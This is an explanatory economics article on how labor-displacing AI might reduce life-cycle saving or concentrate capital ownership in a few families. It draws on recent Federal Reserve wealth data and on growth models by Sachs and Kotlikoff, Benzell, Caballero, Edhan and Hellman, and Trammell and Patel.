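# How labor-displacing AI would reshape life-cycle saving and who owns capital

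## How people save over a lifetime and who owns capital now

A household's capital is anything it owns that yields income or can later be sold, such as shares, bonds, a house or a business. Most people who own capital built it up slowly by saving part of their wages for old age. Their savings fund offices, machines and software, so one generation's retirement savings become the equipment the next generation works with.

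Labor-displacing AI does tasks people were paid for, so demand for their work falls. People whose wages fell sharply would have little to save. Some economists expect total saving to shrink, so that a technical advance leaves later generations poorer, an outcome they call immiserizing growth. Others expect capital to be plentiful but owned almost entirely by a few families. A more hopeful group thinks wages and savers would adjust. Some AI researchers doubt that owning capital would be enough to protect people. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop needing human work.

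### The life-cycle hypothesis

The standard account of why people save is the life-cycle hypothesis, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out in a 1954 essay, *Utility Analysis and the Consumption Function*. They started from the observation that people dislike sharp swings in how much they can spend. Wages stop at retirement but the need for food and heating does not, so people who plan ahead spend less than they earn while working and live on the savings afterwards. This is called life-cycle saving.

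The simplest version leaves out interest, inheritance and bad luck. Take a person with N working years ahead of her, T years of life left in all, and a constant wage w. Her lifetime earnings are wN. If she spends the same amount every year until she dies, she can spend

c = wN/T

a year. While working she saves the rest, w − wN/T, which comes to w(T − N)/T. Her saving rate is therefore the fraction of her remaining life that she will spend in retirement. With 40 years of work, 60 years of life and a wage of $60,000, she spends $40,000 a year and saves $20,000. Her wealth climbs in a straight line to $800,000 on the day she retires, then falls in a straight line to zero over the next 20 years.

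The same arithmetic gives the wealth of a whole economy. Suppose the population is constant, with equal numbers of people at every age. The old then sell assets exactly as fast as the young buy them, so net saving is zero. The stock of wealth is still large, even though nobody is rich or inherits anything. It equals (T − N)/2 years of national income, or half the length of retirement, which here means ten years' income. The stock is also proportional to the wage. Economists build on this picture with overlapping-generations models, in which young workers save, old people live on what they saved, and each generation's saving is the next one's capital.

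The return on wealth is the yearly income and gains per dollar of assets owned. For example, a share that costs $100, pays a $2 dividend and ends the year at $105 has returned 7 percent. If the worker in the example earns a steady 3 percent after inflation, she can spend about $50,100 a year and needs to save only $9,900. She retires with about $745,000, nearly half of it from returns. Returns differ between families, and richer families may well earn higher returns.

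Interest also makes it possible to put a price on future wages. Human wealth is their present value, the lump sum today that would be worth as much as the whole stream of pay:

H = w/(1 + r) + w/(1 + r)² + … + w/(1 + r)ᴺ

where r is the interest rate. For $60,000 a year over 40 years at 3 percent, H is about $1.39 million. A life-cycle saver decides what to spend by looking at H plus whatever she already owns. The median American family with a head under 35 had a net worth of $33,000 in 2025, according to Beren (2026), in *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed*. That is about a fortieth of the human wealth in the example. For most young people future wages are nearly everything they have, and a fall in wages could wipe out much of it without touching a bank account.

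### How income splits between work and ownership

National income is split between pay for work, called the labor share, and income from owning capital, called the capital share. Whether machines raise or lower the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital and labor can replace each other. Formally, it is the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a one percent change in the wage relative to the rental price of a machine.

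If capital per worker rises by 10 percent, machines are more plentiful, so each one earns less relative to a worker. With an elasticity of 2, each machine's relative earnings drop by about 5 percent, but there are 10 percent more machines per worker, so owners' income rises by about 5 percent relative to labor's. With an elasticity of 0.5, each machine's relative earnings drop by about 17 percent, and owners' income falls by about 9 percent relative to labor's. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. More capital per worker therefore raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

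AI could change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, because it widens the range of work that machines can do. In the limiting case of full automation, machines could do all paid work, and no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Wages would follow that cost, and the labor share of income could shrink toward zero as machines accumulated.

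### The routes to ownership

People most often come to own capital by saving from their wages, and in the United States they do this largely through retirement accounts. The main ones are the 401(k), which an employer offers and often contributes to, and the individual retirement account (IRA), which people open themselves.

Buying a home is a second form of saving from wages. Each mortgage payment turns a little of the month's pay into a share of the house, and the owner keeps any rise in its price. In 2022, median net worth was $396,200 for homeowning families and $10,400 for renting families, according to *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022*, a Federal Reserve report. Owning did not cause all of that gap, since homeowners tend to be older and better paid. Lenders want to see a steady wage before granting a mortgage, so this form of saving also depends on having a job.

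A founder can become rich without ever having saved much, because her shares start with no value and become valuable if the firm succeeds. Wages matter less for founders, although many live on savings or a spouse's pay in the early years.

People also receive wealth as bequests, at or before the giver's death, and economists have long disagreed about how much of all wealth comes this way. Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers estimated in 1981 that transfers between generations accounted for about four fifths of American wealth. Modigliani answered in 1988 that the figure was nearer one fifth. Much of the difference arises because Kotlikoff and Summers counted the returns that heirs earn on an inheritance as inherited wealth, while Modigliani counted them as the heirs' own saving. The share matters for AI because falling wages would directly reduce life-cycle saving but hardly affect inherited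 fortunes.

Some reformers propose universal basic capital, which would give every person an ownership stake in productive assets rather than a cash income. This would let people own capital without saving from wages or receiving wealth from their parents.

Unlike all of these, a pay-as-you-go pension, such as most of US Social Security, is a public pension that the state pays out of current workers' taxes, so no fund of capital on the scale of the promises builds up behind it. In the interest-free example, with two workers for every retired person, a 10 percent tax takes $6,000 a year from each worker and gives each retired person $12,000. Over her life the worker pays in $240,000 and gets $240,000 back, so she can still spend $40,000 a year. But she now needs only $560,000 of her own at retirement, not $800,000. The other $240,000 is a claim on the wages of younger people, which she cannot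 sell or leave to anyone.

### What American families own

The best data on ownership in the United States come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run in its modern form every three years since 1989. The Federal Reserve published the 2025 results in October 2026 as *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*. The survey's main measure is net worth, which is what a family owns minus what it owes. This measure excludes future Social Security payments and traditional pensions, so it understates what many middle-wealth families have to live on in old age.

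The median U.S. family had a net worth of $215,900 in 2025, and the mean was $1,241,500, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). The mean was almost six times the median, a sign that a small number of families own a great deal. The median had risen 2 percent since 2022 after inflation, which is too little to count as a change. The survey rests on a limited sample, with 4,367 interviews in 2025, so the Fed publishes standard errors with its estimates. *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), a post on the small blog Bureaucracy Times, uses them to calculate that the rise was less than half of one standard error.

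Age matters a great deal, as Beren's list of the survey's medians makes plain:

| Age of family head | Median net worth, 2025 | Compared with the median for all families |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 | 15% |
| 35 to 44 | $155,600 | 72% |
| 45 to 54 | $253,700 | 118% |
| 55 to 64 | $411,900 | 191% |
| 65 to 74 | $431,300 | 200% |
| 75 and older | $504,900 | 234% |

Wealth rises through working life, as Modigliani and Brumberg would expect, but it does not show the fall they would expect after retirement. Families whose head is 75 or older are now the richest age group, and their median wealth rose 37 percent in three years. There are about 18 million such households, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*.

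The table is weaker evidence against the life-cycle hypothesis than it looks. The survey interviews different families each time (EconoTimes, *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%*, 2026), so the table compares people born in different decades rather than following the same people through retirement. The Fed attributes the gain among the oldest mainly to the rising value of their retirement accounts, and a strong stock market can increase retired people's wealth faster than they spend it. Richer people also tend to live longer, which raises the median among survivors. But some of the gap between theory and data is probably real, because old people do not know how long they will live or what care will cost, and many want to leave something to their children.

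By contrast, median net worth for families under 35 fell 23 percent, from $42,700 to $33,000, and their mean fell by a third. The Fed attributes the drop mainly to a decline in the value of businesses that young families own, so it would be a mistake to read it as an early sign of AI's effects. EconoTimes notes that the group's median was only about $18,000 in 2019, so young families kept more than half of their unusual pandemic-era gain.

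Retirement accounts are common but typically not very large. In 2025, 54.9 percent of all families had one, and the median balance was $106,000, up 11 percent since 2022 (Revell 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). Counting traditional pensions as well, 65.1 percent of families with a head under 65 took part in some plan, as did about 70 percent of those with a head aged 45 to 64. These rates make families' saving look slightly better than it is, because a family with a small IRA from years ago counts the same as one that pays the maximum into a 401(k) every year (Beren 2026, *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%*). Households aged 55 to 69 hold about half of all the money in 401(k)-type workplace accounts.

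The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) found that among the middle 60 percent of families by net worth, retirement assets grew as a share of financial assets in every demographic group between 1992 and 2022. These assets depend more directly on a paycheck than any other form of ownership, because workers contribute out of their wages and employers contribute only for their own employees.

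Most families own some stock, but a small share of them hold most of its value. About 56 percent own stock directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent in 2022. Only 19 percent own shares directly. Among these direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). The top 10 percent own 88 percent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*). Stock in retirement accounts is spread more evenly, so this figure overstates how concentrated stock ownership is overall.

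*Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, reported that the median net worth of "the richest one-tenth" was $3.6 million, up 31 percent. That group is the top tenth by usual income, meaning what a family earns in a normal year, and its exact median was $3,669,900. The top tenth by wealth is a different set of families, since a retired couple can have a large fortune and a modest income. In 2022, the top tenth by wealth had a median net worth of about $3.8 million and a mean of $7.8 million. The median for the poorest quarter by wealth fell from $3,800 to $1,700 between the two surveys.

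The Fed described wealth inequality as "little changed" over the three years. The blog Bureaucracy Times objects that the Fed's own tables show the top pulling away from the bottom. The tables give the blog some support, though a fall of $2,100 at the bottom barely changes the national total. The Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine the survey with quarterly totals for the whole economy (FRED, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), show a clearer trend. The richest 1 percent of households held 31.7 percent of all household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about $55 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind*, 2026). By November 2026 the latest figure was 32.5 percent, the highest since the series began in 1989, while the entire bottom half held 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S.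 Household Wealth*, 2026).

The largest fortunes follow a regular pattern that economists call a Pareto tail. Each time the wealth threshold doubles, say from $100 million to $200 million and then to $400 million, the number of families above it falls by roughly the same proportion. A smaller drop means a thicker tail and more concentrated wealth.

All these figures come from a high point in the stock market. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A crash would temporarily reduce the share of wealth held at the top, but it would also erase a good part of the value of many ordinary retirement accounts.

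### The labor share today

The labor share, the part of the value businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has been falling for decades. In the official series, which covers businesses outside farming, it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, noted that the first estimate for the quarter, 52.9 percent, was already the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47 percent covers profit, wear on buildings and machines, and some taxes.

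A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. That share fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. At the 1980 share, employees would receive about $2 trillion more a year, or $12,000 each on average.

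Most of this decline came before current AI systems, and Axios lists older causes for it, including factory robots, weaker unions, and production moving abroad. Pay can also rise while workers' share falls. Median household income, after inflation, was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984. The evidence of job loss from AI is still mixed. Some 2026 studies find weaker employment among young people in the most exposed occupations, while others find no broad effect.

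## The case that lost wages would cut saving and make later generations poorer

Average wages have historically risen along with output per worker. The argument for immiserizing growth, in which falling wages cut saving, goes against that experience. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents the argument in its simplest form.

### Machines that compete with the young

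In their model everyone lives for two periods, youth and old age. Young people start with no skills or property, earn an unskilled wage, and save part of it. They can put their savings into machines or their own training, and in old age they live on the income from both. Nobody leaves a bequest, which is a striking assumption for Kotlikoff, because he and Summers had argued that inheritance accounts for most American wealth.

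Production takes two steps:

N = L + uM

Q = πN^a S^(1−a)

L is the number of unskilled workers, M is the number of machines, and u is the number of unskilled workers whose work one machine can do. N is therefore all the routine work done by people and machines. S is skilled work, which old people do. Q is output, π is the general level of productivity, a is the share of output paid for routine work, and 1 − a is the share paid for skilled work. Machines compete directly with unskilled workers but make skilled workers more valuable by giving each of them more routine work to direct.

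The unskilled wage equals what one more unskilled worker adds to output:

W = aπ(S/N)^(1−a)

When machines improve, u rises and so does N, while S cannot change until another generation has trained. S/N falls, and the wage falls with it. This always happens in the example because a machine is a perfect substitute for an unskilled worker. Sachs and Kotlikoff also give a condition for less extreme cases. The unskilled wage falls if

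ε_ML > ε_SN/θ

where ε_ML is the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers, ε_SN is the elasticity between routine and skilled work, and θ is the share of output that goes to skilled workers. In the formula for Q above, ε_SN is 1. If skilled workers receive 40 percent of output, the unskilled wage falls whenever ε_ML is greater than 2.5. Below that, better machines raise the pay of unskilled workers, and the rest of the argument never starts.

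### The worked example

Sachs and Kotlikoff set L = 1 and π = 10, and assume that the young spend half their wage at once (β = 0.5). They report a = 0.5, but their results, including a labor share of 68 percent, follow only from a = 0.6. Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras also had to use 0.6 to reproduce these results in *Automation and Welfare* (2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. The figures below use a = 0.6.

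At the start, u = 1, so a machine does the work of one person. Savers divide their savings between machines and training so that both earn the same return, which happens when N is 1.5 times S. The young earn 5.10 and save 2.55, putting 1.13 into machines and 1.42 into training. Each unit they save returns 5.10 in old age, or about 5.6 percent a year if a period lasts 30 years.

In period 3, without warning, u rises to 10 and stays there.

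| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Saving by the young | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skilled work | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Output | 18.1 | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Income of the old | 13.0 | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |
| Lifetime welfare of those now young | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

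The wage halves at once, while the income of the old nearly quadruples because they own all the machines and all the skills. The old spend this gain, and the young can save only half as much as their parents did. The next generation therefore starts with fewer machines and much less skill, and its wage falls to 2.03. From period 5 on, output stays 25 percent higher than before the change and the wage stays 60 percent lower. The only people who end up better off are those who were young in period 2 and old when the machines improved.

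Lifetime welfare in the table is the geometric average of what a person spends in youth and in old age. In the long run she spends 1.02 rather than 2.55 while young, and 20.6 rather than 13.0 when old. The 60 percent cut early in life outweighs the 58 percent gain later, so growth is immiserizing: she is worse off even though the economy produces more.

The example shows less of a downward spiral than the accompanying story. After the change, savers again divide their money so that machines and training earn the same return, which now requires N to be 15 times S. That ratio fixes the wage at 2.03 however much people save. Sachs and Kotlikoff also consider a case where savers see the improvement coming. In period 2 those savers still save 2.55, but they buy more machines and less training, and the wage drops straight to 2.03. So the second fall in the wage comes from the switch toward machines,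 while the fall in saving explains the drop in output from 51.9 to 22.7. If machines were good but imperfect substitutes for workers, lower saving would also reduce wages, since a worker with less capital and fewer skilled colleagues produces less.

The loss to later generations also depends on a fairly narrow choice of numbers. In this version of the model, the long-run wage changes in proportion to u^−(1−a) and the return on saving in proportion to u^a. Later generations lose if 1 − a is greater than (1 − β)a, so with β = 0.5 they lose only when a is below two thirds. Sachs and Kotlikoff's value of 0.6 is just below that limit. Ghazanchyan and colleagues ran the model with a = 0.74 and a 35 percent rise in u. The wage fell from 2.82 to 2.61, but people from the fourth generation on were better off than before because the higher return on their savings outweighed the lower wage. Impatient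 people, with a higher β, gain less from a high return and are more likely to lose.

Sachs and Kotlikoff's evidence that machines were already moving income from young to old is suggestive at best. In American census data, the median income of men aged 45 to 54 exceeded that of men aged 25 to 34 by 4 percent in 1950, 11 percent in 1970 and 41 percent in 2011. For women, the gap narrowed slightly after 1970. Sachs and Kotlikoff think men may have been more exposed to the decline of factory work, and accept that competition from low-paid workers abroad explains part of the trend.

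Automation may reduce skills in a way that their model leaves out. People learn many jobs by doing the easier parts first, and Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) use an overlapping-generations model to study how long-run output changes when machines take over those junior tasks. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices work for experienced workers in exchange for mentoring. Automation makes the novices' labor worth less, so some end up with less productive mentors. Losing junior tasks or having less productive mentors could leave the next generation less skilled even if saving held up.

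### A transfer that leaves every generation better off

If a machine can do more than before, it should be possible to make everyone better off, and Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a way to do it. In period 3 the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 machines from the old, again without warning. Those machines earn 6.3. The government spends 0.25 replacing them, since a machine lasts one period, and gives the remaining 6.07 to the young, raising their income from 2.5 to 8.6. It does the same in every later period.

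The old still do very well, with lifetime welfare of 10.5 rather than 11.2, compared with 5.76 for the generation before them. Lifetime welfare for later generations settles at about 16, nearly three times the original level. Much of their income now comes from a publicly owned stock of machines that nobody can use up in old age, and their higher income also leads them to save more.

The surprise matters because savers who expected the levy would have put more into training, which the government does not take, and less into machines. The calculation shows that the technology produces enough for everyone to gain, but not that a government would collect and invest the money this neatly.

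### Old software as a rival to new workers

Sachs and Kotlikoff returned to the question with two co-authors in *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015), this time modeling software that lasts. Their economy produces "corn", which stands for goods that capital and software can produce, and "prayer", which stands for services that only people can provide. High-tech workers can write software or provide services, and low-tech workers only provide services. As in the earlier model, people work when young, live on their savings when old and leave nothing to their children.

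The stock of software changes according to

A(now) = δA(before) + zH

where A is the stock of working software, δ is the share of the previous period's software that still works, H is the number of people writing software and z is how much each of them writes. At the start δ is zero, so every generation has to write all its software again. Then δ jumps to 0.7 and stays there. A period lasts 30 to 40 years, so this corresponds to a company that needs to replace about 1 percent of its code each year.

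At first, software that lasts longer is worth more, so high-tech workers move into writing it and their pay rises. In the main simulation, which treats the two kinds of worker as interchangeable in services, wages rise by 7.6 percent and national income peaks 7.8 percent above its old level. People who are young at the time gain the equivalent of 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare. But the stock of old software keeps growing and competes with the workers who write new code. Eventually the remaining coders do little except maintenance, and the other high-tech workers return to providing services, whose price has dropped by 43 percent. Wages end up 24.8 percent below where they began, and people born in the long run are 16.5 percent worse off.

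National income also ends up 4.2 percent lower, which makes this a harsher result than the one from 2012. The stock of software is more than 50 percent larger, but the stock of physical capital is 65 percent smaller. Physical capital shrinks partly because lower wages leave the young with less to invest, and partly because savers spend some of the money that would have paid for buildings and equipment on the rights to existing code. The labor share rises slightly at first, from 75.0 to 75.7 percent, and then falls to 57.5 percent.

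These results assume that the young save 20 percent of their income. When the authors raise that rate to 85 percent and change nothing else, long-run national income is 16.8 percent higher than at the start and later generations gain, although wages are still 2.2 percent lower. The 20 percent rate is much closer to ordinary behavior. The life-cycle worker described earlier, who earned 3 percent on her savings, saved about a sixth of her pay.

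High saving does not always prevent losses either. In another pair of simulations, the young save 70 percent, and the two kinds of worker need each other to provide services. Long-lasting software then makes both kinds better off, with low-tech workers gaining more. But if people also come to spend three quarters of their budget on machine-made goods, up from half, national income is 30.3 percent lower. However, if firms can easily use software and capital in place of each other, extra software keeps its value, coders' pay holds up and later generations do not lose.

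The economist Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, accepts that this force is real but doubts that it would make output shrink. Because each period lasts 30 to 40 years, governments and savers would have decades to respond. Pension funds and state investment funds could anticipate a shortage of capital and invest more, and services that still need people could expand and hire those who lost other work. These are good reasons to doubt that national income would fall, but weaker reasons to doubt that workers' welfare would, which Imas treats as a separate matter.

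Imas also discusses a popular argument, easily confused with this one, that output would collapse because workers without wages could not buy what machines make. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and cheaper goods raise spending only a little, output drops by nearly half. The problem in that argument is too much saving and too little demand, whereas in the models of Sachs, Kotlikoff and Benzell it is too little saving. An economy could hardly have both problems at once, and they would need different remedies. Imas thinks the collapse in demand is unlikely too, partly because people keep finding new things to want.

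### Stagnation instead of decline

A milder version of the argument is that wages would stop growing, and the economy with them. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, write output as

Y = K^α (N + P)^(1−α)

where K is traditional capital such as buildings and assembly lines, N is now the number of workers, P is the number of robots, each of which does the work of one person, and α is the share of output that goes to traditional capital.

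Adding capital normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because the number of workers who can use it is limited. Robots remove that limit, so investors can build more traditional capital and more robots together, and output grows in proportion. In the standard growth model, where one long-lived household represents everyone, output can then grow forever without further improvements in technology, because the household keeps reinvesting its growing income from capital.

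In an overlapping-generations economy the same technology produces no lasting growth. The young can save only out of wages, and a worker can never earn more than the robot that would replace her. Savers buy robots until these pay the same as traditional capital, which fixes the wage at a constant:

W = (1 − α)[α/(1 − α)]^α

With a constant wage, each generation saves the same amount and passes on the same capital per worker. Workers never become richer or poorer than they were when the first robots arrived.

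Gasteiger and Prettner show that the economy in their model still stagnates when people work for longer and also earn income from their savings. It also stagnates in a version where robots replace workers only imperfectly. A tax on robots that goes to workers can raise incomes a little but does not restart growth. Gasteiger and Prettner do not predict stagnation, but argue that the result depends on an assumption about who saves, which makes little difference in most growth models.

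Gasteiger and Prettner also conclude that bequests would not help, but this conclusion is much less secure. Their formula has no term for the general level of productivity, which amounts to setting it at 1. With α = 1/3, a unit of saving then returns only 0.53 a generation later, and few families would build up wealth that lost nearly half its value every generation. If the same inputs produced ten times as much output, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the same unit would return 5.3. Bequests would then be large enough for capital to grow without limit, using Gasteiger and Prettner's own values for how much people care about the future.

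### What changes if parents leave money to their children

All the results so far depend on the old spending nearly everything they own. Ghazanchyan and colleagues changed only this assumption in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, by having parents care about their children's welfare with a weight φ between 0 and 1. A parent with φ = 0.3 values a gain to her child at 30 percent of the same gain to herself.

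A parent who gives up one unit of spending can invest it and leave her child R units, where R is the return over a generation. If each parent has one child and the family is no better off from one generation to the next, this is worth doing when φR is greater than 1, so the threshold is φ = 1/R. The IMF paper prints a slightly different formula, 1/(1 + R), which does not follow from its own equations, but its simulations show the same pattern. With φ = 0.3, a 35 percent improvement in machines is enough for families to start leaving bequests, and their income and spending keep growing from the next period on. Below the threshold, the model gives the old result of lower income for the young.

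Better machines raise R, which lowers the threshold. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, R rises from 5.1 to 20.3, so the threshold for φ falls from 0.20 to 0.05. A parent who gave her child's welfare a tenth of the weight of her own would then start to leave money. The case for universal immiseration therefore holds only if people are almost completely indifferent to their children, or if something else stops them from passing wealth on.

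Benzell and colleagues reply that the evidence against this kind of altruism is very strong, citing studies of whether parents and their adult children share resources as a single dynasty would. But the life-cycle model also describes the old poorly. The oldest American families are the richest, and whatever their reasons for holding on to wealth, they may leave much of it behind when they die. These bequests would support investment whether or not they were intended.

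The IMF authors note that about half of households plan to leave an estate. When they simulate an economy where only half of families can afford a bequest, they find that public money is needed to pay for the schooling of the rest. This version is probably the most realistic. Bequests would maintain the total amount of capital, but a child whose parents owned nothing would still face the lower wage and would inherit nothing to offset it. Capital would then be plentiful, and the concern would be that inheritance had become the main source of wealth.

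In the IMF paper's original model, machines replace only unskilled workers. The paper also models AI as a second type of machine that is an imperfect substitute for skilled workers. When these machines improve by 16 percent and the older type by 6 percent, the wages of both groups rise. Unskilled pay rises because more skilled work gets done, which makes routine work relatively scarce. When both types improve by 16 percent, the wages and spending of the young fall again. The paper concludes that AI improves the welfare of all generations, but its simulations support this only if AI advances faster than ordinary automation.

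### Saving by the owners of machines

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about saving by changing who does it. Workers in this model own nothing and spend their whole wage, so a fall in wages cannot reduce saving at all. A separate group of capitalists owns everything, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. The return they need in order to hold on to their wealth is

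R = ρ/(1 + θw)

where w is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is how much they like being wealthy. The richer they are, the lower the return they will accept and the more they save. AI moves income from workers to capitalists, who then save more, and the extra saving pays for more capital.

This allows for two stable outcomes, one with little capital and AI and one with a lot of both. Wages are higher in the second, although workers receive a smaller share of output. While firms are adding AI, wages are flat because AI workers and ordinary capital grow in step. Wages rise again only once data, electricity or firms' ability to absorb AI limits its use, so that further investment goes into equipment for people to use. The wage gains Caballero describes therefore depend on a limit to how much AI firms can use, and with full automation there may be no such limit.

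The economy also does not reach the better outcome by itself, because it stays where it is if investors judge returns correctly from the start. Investors have to overestimate the returns on AI for a time and build more capital than they otherwise would. If they build enough before they become disillusioned, the economy settles at the higher level. Otherwise, it slides back.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask a more exact question, which is when automation stops needing workers' savings. They separate three kinds of income: wages, income from physical capital, and income from "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do the work of people but that someone can own and build more of. Their condition for what they call breakaway is that a surplus B is positive:

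B = σ_K Y_K + σ_Λ Y_Λ − T > 0

Y_K is income from physical capital, Y_Λ is income from artificial labor, and σ_K and σ_Λ are the fractions of each that the owners save. T is the minimum cost of maintaining the existing capital and AI and continuing automation at the required pace. The condition does not include wages. Suppose physical capital and artificial labor each earn a third of national income, and owners save 30 percent of both. They then save 20 percent of national income, and breakaway has happened if maintenance and further automation cost less than that.

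Before breakaway, automation that cuts wages too quickly can reduce the saving that pays for the next round of automation, as Sachs and Kotlikoff worry. After breakaway, this no longer happens. But the surplus can disappear again, because the last few tasks may be expensive to automate. When the stocks of capital and AI are constant, staying in surplus requires each further step of automation to add at least as much to owners' saving as it adds to the cost of going further. A step can do this even if it lowers output, because it moves income from workers to owners, whose saving counts.

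Breakaway can come long before machines do all the work, and it does not determine whether wages rise or fall. When automation is nearly complete, building more artificial labor lowers total labor income if people and AI are close enough substitutes, and raises it if they are not. If physical capital earns a third of output, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 3. Total labor income could also shrink because fewer jobs are left, even if the remaining workers earn as much as before or more.

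Edhan and Hellman take the saving rates σ_K and σ_Λ as given, and much of the disagreement is over their values. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model the old own all the capital and spend all the income from it, so both rates are zero and breakaway can never happen. In Caballero's model the rates rise as capitalists grow wealthier, and capitalists could pay for the machines without help from workers.

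## The case that capital would concentrate in a few families for good

If owners can pay for new machines out of their own income, as Edhan and Hellman describe for an economy past breakaway, capital can keep growing while most people save nothing. In their widely discussed *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that a few families would then own nearly all of it. Their title plays on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so their fortunes outgrow the economy until a war, a wasteful heir or a heavy tax shrinks them. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but that his account will probably hold in the future.

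### How capital used to limit its own rewards

A carpenter has two hands, so a third hammer is worth less to them than the first two. As long as capital needs workers to operate it, adding capital lowers what each unit earns. It also raises the value of an hour's work, because each worker has more to work with.

When the capital stock grows by 1 percent and the number of workers stays the same, the yield on each unit of capital falls by (1 − α)/e percent and wages rise by α/e percent, where e is the elasticity of substitution and α is the capital share. If α is 0.4 and e is 0.5, the yield falls by 1.2 percent and wages rise by 0.8 percent. Owners as a group then earn 0.2 percent less, even though they own 1 percent more capital. Each saver still gains from her own saving, but it lowers other owners' income and raises workers' wages.

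If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, e, is 2, a 1 percent increase in capital lowers the yield by only 0.3 percent. Owners' income rises by 0.7 percent and wages by 0.2 percent. If machines could do everything a worker does, new capital would not need more workers, and the yield would hardly fall.

Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think e has long been below 1. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be a strange coincidence if capital could easily replace labor. Countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, by Knoblach and colleagues, found firm support, at least for the United States, for the view that capital does not easily replace labor. Inventors also focus mostly on saving labor, which makes sense if labor is the bottleneck.

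Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the 20th century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since. Trammell and Patel's account implies that the capital share in both countries should have risen, but it dipped. They answer that governments there regulated capital unusually tightly then. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and corrected for depreciation and prices. The recent fall in the American labor share fits their account less neatly.

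### From a high capital share to a spiral

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is plentiful. People might still have jobs, possibly at very high wages. But capital income would keep growing faster than wages, so capital's share of income would approach 1, and a person's income would depend almost entirely on what she owned.

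The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every family held its wealth as a share of one fund that owned all the country's capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as wages faded out. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

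However, families do not all own the same mix of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house isn't used to produce computers, robots or energy. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is far more concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for ownership of these shares is at least about 0.9.

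So far this describes a single jump in inequality. Trammell and Patel note that inequality would then settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95, if all families had the same tax rates, risk of sudden losses, saving rates, and returns on wealth. If saving rates or returns differ, inequality keeps rising, because capital accumulation by the rich no longer lowers their returns or raises wages.

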